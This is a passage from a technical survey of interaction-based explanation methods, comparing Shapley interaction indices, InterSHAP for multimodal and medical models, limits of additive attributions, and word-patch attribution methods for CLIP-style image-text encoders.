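Tsai and colleagues think the answer should be close to −0.1, which favours their index, Faith-Shap. Dhamdhere and colleagues support theirs, Shapley-Taylor, with the model $x_1+x_2+x_3+c\,x_1x_2x_3$, where each $x$ is 1 if the feature is present. They expect each feature to get 1 and each pair $c/3$. Shapley-Taylor gives these values, while Faith-Shap gives $1-c/6$ and $c/2$. With $c=12$, each feature gets −1 under Faith-Shap even though adding it always raises the score. Each example depends on whether a single-feature term should describe the feature alone or its part in the best overall fit, so neither shows that one index is right.

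Majority voting, also from Dhamdhere and colleagues, is a more worrying case. Let the score be 1 if at least two of three features are present, and 0 otherwise. The joint effect of any pair is 1 without the remaining feature and −1 with it, so the pair gets 0 under the Shapley interaction index, Banzhaf and Faith-Shap. Faith-Shap then gives each single feature 1/3, as it would if the three features contributed equally and additively. Only under Shapley-Taylor is the interaction nonzero, at 1/3 per pair. Zeros for every pair therefore don't show that a model is additive.

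All this disagreement comes from effects that involve more features than a single term of the explanation can cover. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all exactly recover the model's terms when the order is high enough. At order 3, they all assign 1 to the sarcasm detector's three features together and 0 to everything else. But with twenty features, an explanation of order 3 has 1,350 terms, and nobody knows beforehand whether order 3 is enough.

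Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, call the choice of a unique Shapley interaction index an open question. In practice it can follow from what someone wants to know:

- Faith-Shap suits someone who wants a short formula that predicts the scores of masked inputs.
- Shapley-Taylor gives the effect of each feature on the bare reference input, and divides whatever remains among the pairs.
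- The Shapley interaction index measures how much one feature's presence changes another's Shapley value.
- The Banzhaf index gives the average joint effect when a coin toss decides whether each other feature stays.

The sign of the interaction between two words can depend on the index and the order used to compute it, so an explanation that reports "the interaction" without naming both is incomplete.

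### Whole modalities as players

InterSHAP, which Wenderoth and colleagues compared with EMAP, applies the Shapley interaction index to whole modalities. An image and a text count as two players, so there are only four coalitions to evaluate, however many words and pixels they contain. Wenderoth and colleagues mask a modality by substituting the same modality from other examples and averaging the results. They explain the probability of the predicted class.

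For each example, the method fills a square table with one row and one column per modality. The entry $\phi_{ij}$ for two different modalities is half of their Shapley interaction, because each pair appears twice in the table. The diagonal entry $\phi_{ii}$ is the modality's Shapley value minus its interaction entries. InterSHAP is the sum of the absolute values off the diagonal divided by the sum of all absolute values in the table. With the empty input as the baseline, the combining classifier's table for the skunk meme has 0.4 in both interaction entries and zeros on the diagonal, so its InterSHAP is 100%. The adding classifier's table has 0.4 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, so its InterSHAP is 0%. InterSHAP therefore distinguishes the two classifiers even though their Shapley values are the same.

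There are two versions for a dataset. The global one averages each entry over the examples before taking absolute values:

$$\text{InterSHAP}=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}\big|\operatorname{mean}_a\phi^{a}_{ij}\big|}{\sum_{i,j}\big|\operatorname{mean}_a\phi^{a}_{ij}\big|}$$

The local one takes absolute values within each example $a$, calculates that example's share, and only then averages the shares.

The difference matters when interactions have opposite signs. Suppose text and image have main effects of 0.2 each for two memes, and their joint effect is 0.8 for one meme and −0.8 for the other. Each meme has a local share of 0.8/1.2, or 67%, but the global share is zero because the joint effects cancel. Wenderoth and colleagues designed the global share this way so that effects with no consistent direction would not inflate it. As a result, the global share can be low even when every prediction involves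 strong interactions. Main effects can cancel too, which would raise the global share.

On their synthetic data, the two versions give these shares for the same networks:

| What the data contain | Global share | Local share (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| The answer in one modality only | 0.2% | 3.4 ± 5.2% |
| The answer only in the combination | 98.0% | 85.8 ± 12.1% |
| The whole answer in both modalities | 38.6% | 37.3 ± 25.0% |
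| No pattern at all | 57.8% | 40.0 ± 13.3% |

Part of the gap between the columns comes from masking. When Wenderoth and colleagues replaced the network with the exact rule behind the combination data, the global share was 99.7% and the local share was 96.9%. They suggest that masking errors average out over a dataset but remain in individual examples. The rest of the drop to 85.8%, and most of the spread, comes from how the network processes different examples.

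A network can reach an InterSHAP of 57.8% on random data, so a high share is a poor goal in itself. *MSCR* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports a rise in InterSHAP as one sign that its training method works. It also measures accuracy on the examples that its single-modality predictors get wrong. This is better evidence, because an interaction learned from noise wouldn't improve that accuracy.

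### The drop with more modalities

InterSHAP is harder to interpret with more than two modalities. On data where the label depends only on the combination of modalities, the global share fell from 98.0% with two modalities to 88.8% with three and 64.1% with four. Wenderoth and colleagues give two reasons. The label is positive only if exactly one modality contains a hidden 1, so two 1s are enough to show that it is negative. The networks also learned the larger tasks less well, with F1 scores of 79.2 for three modalities and 76.4 for four. Wenderoth and colleagues could not rule out that InterSHAP itself contributed.

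The sarcasm detector depends entirely on a combination of three inputs, but its InterSHAP share is only 75% because InterSHAP counts the diagonal entries as effects of single modalities. The six off-diagonal entries are 1/4 each and sum to 3/2, and the three diagonal entries are −1/6 each and sum to 1/2 in absolute value. These diagonal entries are the same corrections that appeared in Faith-Shap. For a detector that needs four inputs at once, the share would be 67%.

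The rule in the synthetic data is milder because it also contains effects of smaller groups. InterSHAP's formula, applied to the rule itself with each hidden bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, gives about 92% for three modalities and 88% for four. The index and the rule therefore explain most of the drop with three modalities but less than half of it with four. The rest probably comes from what the networks failed to learn.

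### A score for one patient

The brain-tumour study described earlier, *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, covers 575 patients and combines images of tumour tissue with measurements of gene activity. It explains the logarithm of the predicted risk, since converting this to the risk itself would create interactions. Here are the results for the 115 patients in the test set:

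| Network | Concordance | Interaction share (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple concatenation | 0.636 | 4.82 ± 4.65% |
| Gated | 0.807 | 4.45 ± 4.94% |
| Bilinear | 0.819 | 3.72 ± 3.16% |
| Cross-attention | 0.814 | 3.03 ± 2.64% |

The cross-attention network has the lowest share, although it is designed to relate each modality to the other. The bilinear network multiplies image features by gene features, yet its share is only 3.7%. A product can look nearly additive if both factors stay close to large averages. For example, raising both factors from 10 to 11 increases their product by 21, with 20 coming from the separate changes and 1 from the interaction.

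The percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. For the cross-attention network, the share was 3.0% when average features replaced a missing modality, 3.5% with features from random patients, and 12.1% with zeros. For the simplest network, ten-fold cross-validation gave 1.05% instead of 4.82%. The study contains no explanation for this difference.

The study's formula also differs from the one in Wenderoth and colleagues' paper in two ways. It takes absolute values for each patient before adding them up, so interactions with opposite signs don't cancel. It also compares the interaction with full Shapley values, each of which already includes half of the joint effect. In the study's worked example, the scores are 0 with neither modality, 0.4 with the image, 0.6 with the genes and 1.05 with both. The study puts the interaction at 2.4%, while the original formula gives 0.05/1.05,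 or 4.8%. Correcting for this would roughly double the published shares, but the networks would still be mostly additive on average.

That average is a poor guide to any particular patient, because the standard deviations are about as large as the means. The study attributes this spread to differences between patients, since retraining with new seeds changed the results much less. Because a share can't be negative, a spread this wide suggests that many patients are close to zero and a few are far above the average. A doctor therefore can't infer from a mean of 3% that separate explanations of the tissue image and the gene data will be adequate for the next patient.

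Patients with above-median shares survived for a median of 33.6 months, against 114.0 months for the others. They were also older and had poorer physical function, but the association remained after adjustment for age, sex, tumour type and physical function. The study warns against reading this as independent evidence about prognosis, because the share is calculated from the network's own predictions, which already track survival. It suggests that a high share might mark patients whose tissue and genes give conflicting indications, but it has not tested this.

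A share is also a ratio, so it can be high because the main effects are small. If the tissue image and the genes barely move a patient's risk from the average, a trivial interaction can have a large share. The joint effect itself is more useful. If it is 0.3 on the log-risk scale, the network's predicted risk for this patient is 35% higher than it would be if the two effects, measured against a patient with average features, simply added. A doctor could reasonably conclude that neither modality's explanation is complete without the other. The number doesn't identify the genes or the regions of tissue involved, and it would be just as large if the network had learned the combination from noise.

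## How far an additive explanation can be from the model

The joint effect of two modalities measures how far the sum of their separate effects is from the model's score. An additive explanation over many words and image patches implies a score for every coalition (subset) of them, and each of these scores can differ from the model's by a different amount.

For a coalition $S$, the explanation predicts

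$$g(S)=e_0+\sum_{i\in S}e_i$$

where $e_0$ is a starting level and $e_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$. Its gap from the model is the weighted average of the squared errors,

$$\sum_S w(S)\big(f(S)-g(S)\big)^2$$

with weights that add up to 1. Dividing the gap by the variance of the model's scores under the same weights, and subtracting the result from 1, gives the share of variance explained, $R^2$. An $R^2$ of 1 means that the explanation is exact, and 0 means that it predicts no better than a constant. A negative $R^2$ means that it predicts worse than a constant.

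The best additive explanation depends on how coalitions of features are weighted. Tsai and colleagues explain that weighting all coalitions equally gives each feature its Banzhaf value instead of its Shapley value.

### A prediction that needs every feature

Suppose a model outputs 1 if all $n$ features are present and 0 otherwise, like the sarcasm detector with its three inputs. Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is present and −1 if it is absent. Each factor $(1+s_i)/2$ is then 1 or 0, and multiplying out the product gives

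$$f=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1+s_i}{2}=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{T}\prod_{i\in T}s_i$$

The sum runs over all $2^n$ groups of features $T$, including the empty group, which contributes a constant. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of expansion, a Fourier transform, to explain language models.

If all coalitions count equally, every product except the constant has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the others. The variance of the output is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients. All $2^n-1$ non-constant terms have the same coefficient, and only $n$ of them involve a single feature, so the best additive fit explains

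$$R^2=\frac{n}{2^n-1}$$

| Number of features | $R^2$ of the best additive fit | Its prediction for the full input (correct: 1) | $R^2$ of the Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.50 | −0.90 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.19 | −7.9 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −280 |

The combining classifier from the skunk meme is the two-feature case with its output rescaled to run from 0.1 to 0.9, so its best additive fit explains two thirds of the variance.

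Adding pairs raises $R^2$ from 3/7 to 6/7 with three features, but only from 1% to 5% with ten. In the ten-feature case, explaining more than half of the variance requires groups of up to five features.

An additive explanation does even worse on XOR. For two features, XOR equals $(1-s_1s_2)/2$, which has no single-feature term, so the best additive fit explains none of the variation in the output and gives both features an attribution of 0. The ten-feature version outputs 1 when an odd number of features are present, and even an explanation that includes every group of up to nine features explains none of its variation.

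These figures change if some coalitions count more than others. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, weight each coalition by its chance of occurring if every feature stays with probability $p$. Under these weights, the best additive fit to the all-features rule explains

$$R^2=\frac{n\,p^{\,n-1}(1-p)}{1-p^n}$$

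For ten features, this is 1% when $p=0.5$ and 59% when $p=0.9$. It approaches 100% as $p$ approaches 1, because almost no coalition is then missing more than one feature. Removing any one feature lowers the output by 1, which an additive explanation can reproduce by giving each feature an attribution of 1. But the same explanation gives −1 when two features are missing.

### A good average and a wrong answer

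An explanation can have a high $R^2$ and still be badly wrong about the input being explained. Suppose each of ten features adds 1 to a score, and the score rises by another 10 if all ten are present. The best additive fit over equally weighted coalitions explains 96% of the variance, but it predicts 10.1 for the full input, where the model gives 20. This error lowers $R^2$ only slightly because the full input is one of 1,024 coalitions.

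The Shapley values are 2 for each feature, so they add up to 20 as required. When five features are present, they predict a score of 10, but the model gives 5. Their $R^2$ over equally weighted coalitions is about −9. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) mentions that SHAP also has an $R^2$ below zero for language models when random masks hide parts of the input.

A Shapley explanation always matches the model's output on the full input, so the match is no evidence that it describes the features' effects correctly. A high $R^2$ over random masks is mostly evidence that the explanation is accurate when about half the input is hidden. For a film review of 256 words, almost every random mask keeps between 96 and 160 of them. Someone who wants to know how changing one word would affect the output needs an explanation that is accurate when nearly all the words are present.

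### What pairs add

Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) used *shapiq*, a software package for computing interaction indices, to measure $R^2$ at every order from single features up to all features together. They used Shapley weights but gave the full and empty inputs a finite weight. Their tests included several real machine-learning applications and synthetic games with a single interaction. For games with up to 16 players, the package stores the result for every coalition, so these comparisons need no sampling.

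In the synthetic games, explanations of a given order became less accurate as the interaction involved more features. In the real applications, explanations that included pairwise interactions were much more accurate than Shapley values alone, but higher orders were needed where interactions among large groups of features dominated.

Adding pairwise interactions can make an explanation fit the model much better. For the sarcasm detector, the Shapley values alone have an $R^2$ of −0.90, and adding pairs raises it to 0.81 with Faith-Shap and 0.62 with Shapley-Taylor. Because the detector has three inputs, *shapiq* weights all eight coalitions equally.

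Faith-Shap explanations become more accurate with each order because the index minimises this kind of error. Shapley-Taylor and n-Shapley values do not minimise it, so adding higher-order terms can make them less accurate.

Higher orders also matter more in some applications than in others. In Muschalik and colleagues' examples, explanations of single predictions mostly involve small groups. Larger groups matter more in data valuation, where the players are training examples and the score is the accuracy of a model trained on them. This is encouraging for pairwise explanations of single predictions, but the examples don't show that pairs are enough for a given image and caption.

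Butler and colleagues tested explanations of CLIP on captioned photographs, each with 60 to 85 features (words and image patches). Their additive explanation came from LASSO, a regression that sets small coefficients to zero. Their own method, ProxySPEX, trains decision trees to predict the model's output from masked inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees. As the number of masked inputs grew, LASSO stopped improving while ProxySPEX kept improving. Across CLIP and three text datasets, explanations with interactions were about 15% to 25% more faithful than additive ones. The comparison is fairly direct because both methods learn from masked inputs and are scored on the same measure.

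Baniecki and colleagues fitted explanations with terms for single features and pairs of features to CLIP's similarity scores for 1,000 images and captions. They measured the rank correlation between each explanation's predicted scores for masked inputs and CLIP's actual scores. The correlation was only about 0.5 for three earlier methods and higher for their own.

This difference doesn't measure only what pairs add, because the earlier methods don't fit their explanations to masked inputs. One of them, XCLIP, even includes interactions between words and patches, but it leaves out the effects of single features and the interactions within each modality. Baniecki and colleagues think this is why it does badly.

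The experiments also show that the choice of weights matters. Explanations fitted with $p=0.7$ were more accurate when up to half of the input was missing, and those fitted with $p=0.3$ were more accurate beyond that. The explanation that best describes CLIP near the original image and caption therefore differs from the one that best describes it on a few scattered patches and words.

### Totals over every subset

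You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, add up absolute errors over all coalitions instead of averaging squared ones. The insertion error for a set of features $S$ is the difference between the change in output when $S$ is added to an empty input and the sum of the attributions in $S$. The deletion error is the same comparison when $S$ is removed from the full input:

$$\Big|f(S)-f(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}e_i\Big|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Big|f(N)-f(N\setminus S)-\sum_{i\in S}e_i\Big|$$

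where $N$ is the set of all features.

For the rule that needs every feature, an explanation that gives every feature an attribution of 0 is wrong only for the full input, so its total insertion error is 1. Deletion is much harder to explain, because removing any non-empty set of features lowers the output by exactly 1. To have no deletion error, the attributions in every such set would have to sum to 1. This is impossible with two or more features, because each feature alone would need an attribution of 1, and any pair would then sum to 2.

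You et al. prove a lower bound on the total deletion error for this rule, and another on the total insertion error for a slightly more complex rule. The second rule divides the features into three equal blocks and adds 1 if everything in the first two blocks is present, and another 1 if everything in the last two is present. For both proofs, they write the smallest possible error as a linear program, an optimisation problem that a solver can handle. A companion problem, the dual, then gives a value that the error of any set of attributions must equal or exceed.

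These theorems apply to each fixed number of features and don't establish how fast the bound grows as features are added. You et al. computed the bounds for 2 to 20 features, fitted exponential curves to them, and conjectured that the growth continues.

For deletion, a short argument confirms exponential growth. The features are interchangeable and the total error is convex, so giving them all the same attribution $a$ is as good as any other choice. The total is then

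$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,|1-ka|$$

For even $n$, this is smallest at $a=2/n$, where it equals $\binom{n}{n/2}-1$. The minimum is 251 for ten features and 184,755 for twenty. The claim that the insertion error grows still depends on the fitted curve.

The totals overstate the problem, because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Averaged over the non-empty sets, the smallest possible deletion error is about 0.25 with ten features and 0.18 with twenty. The average insertion error can be much smaller. For the three-block rule with 18 features, an explanation that gives every feature 0 has a total insertion error of 128 over 262,144 sets, or about 0.0005 per set. Because a total can grow while the average shrinks, the growing totals do not establish the conclusion of You et al. that models with one term per feature cannot handle high-dimensional data. The all-zero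 explanation's error at the full input is more serious, because it predicts 0 when the correct output is 2.

They also attribute the errors to correlated features, but the errors come from the interaction. Their theorems don't involve a data distribution, so the same bounds would hold if the features were independent.

### Attributing to groups

*Sum-of-Parts* addresses this problem by assigning contributions to groups of features. A group counts as inserted only when all of its members are present, and as deleted when any member is missing. The rule that needs every feature can then be explained exactly by a single group containing all the features, with a contribution of 1.

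You et al. prove that if a function is a polynomial whose terms involve $m$ different sets of features, $m$ groups are enough to bring both errors to zero. But $m$ can be very large, even for a model that is easy to describe in words. For example, if a model outputs 1 when at least one of ten features is present, its polynomial involves 1,023 sets.

To keep the number of groups small, You and colleagues build a new model around an existing one. One component selects up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the image patches or words. The original model makes a prediction from each group separately, and another component assigns each group a weight, which is often zero. The final prediction is the weighted sum of these predictions.

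The resulting model is less accurate than the original. The error rate rose from 9.7% to 26.7% on photographs and from 31.8% to 36.6% on questions about a text. On simulated maps of matter in the universe, the mean squared error rose from 0.009 to 0.025. No comparable method had lower errors, and five groups worked about as well as twenty. Still, someone who needs to explain the original model's prediction gets an explanation of a less accurate model. None of these tests combined images with text.

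The explanation shows which patches belong to a group and how much the group contributed, but the original model can combine the patches inside the group in any way. If a group contains a dog's face and a patch of grass, for example, its contribution doesn't show whether the grass mattered. The groups and weights also depend on the whole input, so changing a patch outside a group can change that group's contribution.

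### Few interactions, many terms

The all-features rule with ten inputs is an extreme case, and real models may be much easier to explain. Kang and colleagues argue that a few interactions, most of them among fewer than five features, drive the outputs of language models. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 Fourier terms were enough to keep their explanations of a sentiment model and CLIP faithful.

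In 20 examples from these two tasks, strong interactions usually came with strong terms for smaller groups of the same features. If "never" and "fails" interact strongly, for instance, each word will usually have a strong term of its own too. An additive explanation would at least highlight the right words, although it would misrepresent how they work together. XOR lacks this structure, and the examples suggest that interactions like XOR are uncommon among the strongest ones in these models.

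Sparsity depends partly on how one writes the function. The ten-feature rule takes 1,024 terms of equal size in the Fourier expansion, but only one if the explanation can use "all ten are present" as a term. The rule about odd numbers is shorter in the Fourier expansion. Two hundred terms is a tiny fraction of the possible number, but still far more than most people would read for one prediction.

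Including every pair makes the list much longer. One version of CLIP divides an image into 196 patches and can receive a caption of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), which makes 25,425 pairs. Baniecki and colleagues suggest restricting the explanation to the 5,880 pairs of one patch and one token, or to the 2,556 pairs among the 72 features with the largest separate attributions. The second restriction can discard the interactions that an additive explanation misses. Two features related by XOR have attributions of 0, so they would not be among the 72. A selection based on Shapley values would leave out gender and department in the admissions example for the same reason.

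Muschalik and colleagues warn that showing higher-order interactions could overload people with information and lead them to misread the model. Apart from the small MULTIVIZ user studies, there is little evidence on how people use such explanations.

A single interaction can nonetheless be easier to understand than several separate numbers. For the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, which looks like a mistake unless the words are read as a phrase. Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful interaction between both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests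 that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

A reader doesn't have to choose between one number per feature and thousands of pairs. Baniecki and colleagues prove that a pairwise explanation fitted with probability $p$ reduces to the single attributions

$$e_i+p\sum_{j\ne i}e_{ij}$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the interaction between features $i$ and $j$. A tool could show these as a heatmap first and reveal the pairs for any word or patch that the reader selects. With $p=0.5$, though, the heatmap would still look the same for the combining and the adding classifier, so the tool would need to show the largest interactions from the start.

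## Word and image-region interactions in image-text matching

CLIP gives an image and a caption a single score for how well they match. It is a dual encoder, which means that one network turns the image into an embedding and a second network turns the caption into another. The score is the dot product of the two embeddings, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Neither network receives the other's input, so a search engine can embed a million photographs once and compare them with any caption later.

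Additive explanations suit this design poorly because the score multiplies something that depends on the image by something that depends on the caption. A patch showing a dog might raise the score for "a dog on a sofa" and lower it for "an empty sofa". Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, argue that methods with one number per feature give only limited insight into such models. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026), which applies their method to human gaze, goes too far when it calls integrated gradients, a common attribution method, "not applicable to dual encoders". With the caption fixed, the score is an ordinary function of the image, and a heatmap can show which patches matter for the caption as a whole, though not which word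 each patch matches.

### From one score to a table of words and patches

Write $a$ for the image, $b$ for the caption, and $g$ and $h$ for the two encoders, so that $f(a,b)=g(a)\cdot h(b)$. As references, Moeller and colleagues use a black image $r_a$ and a caption $r_b$ made only of padding tokens, the fillers for unused positions. They start from the joint effect of the whole image and the whole caption:

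$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)$$

Because the score is a dot product, this equals

$$\big[g(a)-g(r_a)\big]\cdot\big[h(b)-h(r_b)\big]$$

The remaining task is to divide each bracket among the input's features. Integrated gradients does this for a single output by moving from the reference to the input in a straight line and adding up each feature's effect along the way. Moeller and colleagues do the same for every entry of an embedding. Feature $i$ of the image contributes $(a-r_a)_i\,J^a_{ki}$ to entry $k$, where

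$$J^a_{ki}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial g_k\big(r_a+\alpha(a-r_a)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

They call $J^a$ an integrated Jacobian, since a Jacobian is the table of all derivatives of a function with several outputs. In practice they replace the integral with an average over 50 steps. The caption has its own integrated Jacobian, $J^b$, and combining the two gives

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\,\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}J^b_{kj}\Big)\,(b-r_b)_j$$

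Each patch gets a vector that represents its share of the change in the image embedding, and each word gets a vector that represents its share of the change in the caption embedding. The number for a word and a patch is the dot product of their vectors. Selecting a word gives a heatmap over the image, and selecting a region gives a number for every word.

Apart from the error of the 50-step average, the table adds up exactly to the joint effect. Moeller and colleagues treat it as an approximate breakdown of the score $f(a,b)$ itself, which requires the three terms that contain a reference to be close to zero. A black image doesn't guarantee this. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) defines a dual encoder as a model whose embeddings all have length 1, and notes that CLIP-type models score pairs in this way. The embedding of a black image then also has length 1, and its score with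 a caption is zero only if the two embeddings are at right angles.

Suppose an image and its caption score 0.30. The caption with a black image scores 0.18, the image with a padding caption scores 0.20, and the two references together score 0.15. The table then adds up to 0.30 − 0.18 − 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.07. It leaves out the other 0.23, which is most of the score and consists of the starting level of 0.15, an effect of 0.05 from the image alone and an effect of 0.03 from the caption alone.

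The locations are also approximate because, to save computation, Moeller and colleagues usually apply the method to the encoders' second-to-last hidden layer instead of the original pixels and words. By that layer, each position contains information from the others, so the number for a patch in the corner may partly reflect something in the middle of the image.

### Which objects CLIP finds

Moeller and colleagues used the tables to test whether CLIP connects words to the right image regions, which is called grounding. They took photographs with captions and hand-drawn boxes around objects, selected an object's name in the caption, and checked whether the patch with the highest number was inside that object's box. For one of OpenAI's original CLIP models, the patch was inside the box in 79.0% of cases on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The best of four other interaction methods reached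 54.6% on the same model.

A similar model trained on LAION, a public collection of web images, reached only 63.3%. Further training on COCO captions raised this to 83.2%, although that training used no boxes and rewarded the model only for matching whole images with whole captions. Before this further training, results varied widely by object, with an average of 92% of the positive attribution for "sheep" falling inside the box but only 7% for "snowboard".

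The tables also suggest that CLIP lowers a caption's score for mismatches. In images with two named objects, the total for a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, while the total for a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. To test this with realistic captions, Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in each of 100 captions with a plausible wrong one. The score and the attribution between the replaced word and the object's region each fell in 95.2% of cases. For captions generated from templates, the score fell in 89.1% of cases and the attribution in 74.1%. This is good evidence for the method because these captions, unlike masked ones, resemble CLIP's normal input.

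They then examined about 200 failures for each of three models, counting a case as a failure if less than 20% of the positive attribution fell inside the box. About half came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and sports courts. The rest involved partly hidden objects, unusual scenes, objects the model misidentified, and attributions that extended beyond the edge of the box. Moeller and colleagues suspect that matching whole captions does too little to train a model to distinguish a racket from the court around it.

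However, the box test can't distinguish the model's mistakes from the explanation method's. If a tennis court raises CLIP's score for "racket", a heatmap that highlights the court describes the model correctly, but the test counts it as a failure.

### Fitting single features and pairs

Baniecki and colleagues take a different approach with FIxLIP, the method behind the weighted explanations of CLIP in the previous section. It needs no derivatives, only CLIP's scores for masked images and captions. For the set $M$ of words and patches that remain, it approximates the score $f(M)$ by

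$$\hat f(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

The pairs can join a word to a patch, a word to another word, or a patch to another patch. With $n$ words and patches in total, FIxLIP chooses the numbers that minimise

$$\sum_M p^{|M|}(1-p)^{n-|M|}\big(f(M)-\hat f(M)\big)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability that each feature stays unmasked. Baniecki and colleagues recommend raising $p$ when heavily masked inputs are a problem, since an image with most of its patches missing can be unrecognisable and a few remaining words can be ambiguous. The resulting pair terms are weighted Banzhaf interactions. A variant of FIxLIP uses Shapley weights instead.

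The fit needs many scores, which FIxLIP can compute quickly because the image and caption have separate encoders. It masks the image in many ways and the caption in many ways, embeds each version once, and then takes the dot product of every masked image with every masked caption. For example, 2,048 masked images and 1,024 masked captions give 2,097,152 scores from only 3,072 encoder runs. Baniecki and colleagues used about this many scores per explanation. Reusing the embeddings made running the model more than 20 times faster, but the whole procedure only about five times faster, because the regression and other steps also take time.

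The Shapley variant can't use the shortcut, because nobody knows whether its weights can be split into separate sets for images and captions. It is limited to 131,072 scores in roughly the same running time. By comparison, ordinary heatmap methods for CLIP take about a second.

Scores that reuse the same masked images and captions contain less information than the same number of independent scores. Baniecki and colleagues prove bounds on how much less. In the example above, the estimate of an explanation's average error is at least about as precise as one from 680 independent scores, and at most as precise as one from two million independent scores.

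### Two tests with different winners

To compare methods, Baniecki and colleagues adapted the pointing game to interactions. They joined four labelled photographs into a grid, such as a goldfish, a husky, a pizza and a tractor, and gave CLIP a text naming one to four of the objects. The score is the share of the total interaction strength that has the expected sign: positive between a word and its own photograph, and negative between a word and the other photographs. Chance is 0.25. The results for one CLIP model were:

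| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (a gradient heatmap) | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP, $p=0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Additive methods do badly with four objects because they produce only one heatmap for all the words. If the text names everything in the grid, a good heatmap highlights all four photographs, and only a quarter of the highlighting is in the right place for any one word. The low scores of additive methods confirm that they can't pair words with regions, but don't show that they misjudge how much each patch matters.

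The pointing game also assumes that CLIP responds negatively to every mismatch. Moeller and colleagues found negative totals for only about two thirds of mismatched objects, so even a perfect explanation of CLIP might score below 1.

The second test uses insertion and deletion curves. For each number of features, Baniecki and colleagues search for the sets that the explanation predicts will score highest and lowest. They run CLIP on both sets and add up the differences between the two scores. With interactions, the best set of five features need not contain the best set of four, so they search greedily and don't always find the best set. On 1,000 images and captions from COCO, FIxLIP did well and XCLIP, the method of Moeller and colleagues from the previous section, did poorly.

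The rankings differ because the tests use different parts of an explanation. The pointing game uses only the scores for word-patch pairs, so it doesn't penalize a method that produces only those scores. Insertion and deletion curves also depend on how features of the same kind affect each other. For instance, if two patches show the same elephant, the second may add little once the first is visible. FIxLIP can represent this with a negative score for the pair of patches, while a table of word-patch scores counts both patches in full. The curves also require an explanation that shows whether removing a word or a patch would matter more.

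Moeller and colleagues had earlier reported good results on insertion and deletion, but they masked either the image or the caption and left the other intact. When they removed patches from the image, starting with the most important, the area under the curve of CLIP's scores was 65.9 for their method, 83.4 for the next best and 85.0 for a random order. A lower area is better because it means the score fell faster. When they removed words, InteractionLIME, a version of LIME for two inputs, did slightly better than their method. These tests don't measure how well an explanation ranks words against patches. Moeller and colleagues also compared their method only with others that score pairs of words and patches.

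The two papers also used different references. Moeller and colleagues measure effects against a black image and padding tokens. Baniecki and colleagues replace patches with zeros after CLIP has standardised the colours, which is equivalent to an average grey, and make the text encoder ignore the missing words. They therefore used their curves to test the Moeller table against a different reference from the one used to compute it. This may explain some of the table's poor result, though neither paper measures how much.

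The ranking in the pointing game also depends on the model. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, repeated it with other photographs and newer encoders. With four objects, the scores were:

| Encoder | Moeller and colleagues | FIxLIP |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| MetaCLIP-2 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| SigLIP-2, large | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| SigLIP-2, base | 0.46 | 0.88 |

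Unlike CLIP, SigLIP-2 builds its image embedding with a final layer that pools all the patches. The low scores could come from this design or from how the 2026 paper adapted the method to it.

The same paper also turns an ordinary heatmap method into an interaction method by recalculating the heatmap with different words missing from the caption, then using Shapley values to measure how much each word changes each patch's value. On CLIP with four objects, this raised the score of an attention-based heatmap from 0.25 to 0.90 and required an amount of computation comparable to the original. But the results add up to the heatmap's values, not to CLIP's score, so if the heatmap exaggerates a patch's importance, the results do too.

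### Do words and patches have effects of their own?

Moeller and colleagues hold that a dual encoder's predictions depend on interactions between its two inputs and not on individual features. Baniecki and colleagues consider the separate effects of words and patches, and the interactions within each input, crucial for a faithful explanation. The dot product alone doesn't settle this, because the answer depends on the reference. The effect of the image alone is

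$$f(a,r_b)-f(r_a,r_b)=\big[g(a)-g(r_a)\big]\cdot h(r_b)$$

This is zero if the change in the image embedding is at right angles to the embedding of the reference caption. If the reference caption's embedding is closer to those of photographs than to those of black images, every photograph has a positive effect of its own. In the invented example above, that effect was 0.05. Whether Moeller and colleagues or Baniecki and colleagues are right about a prediction could depend on the reference.

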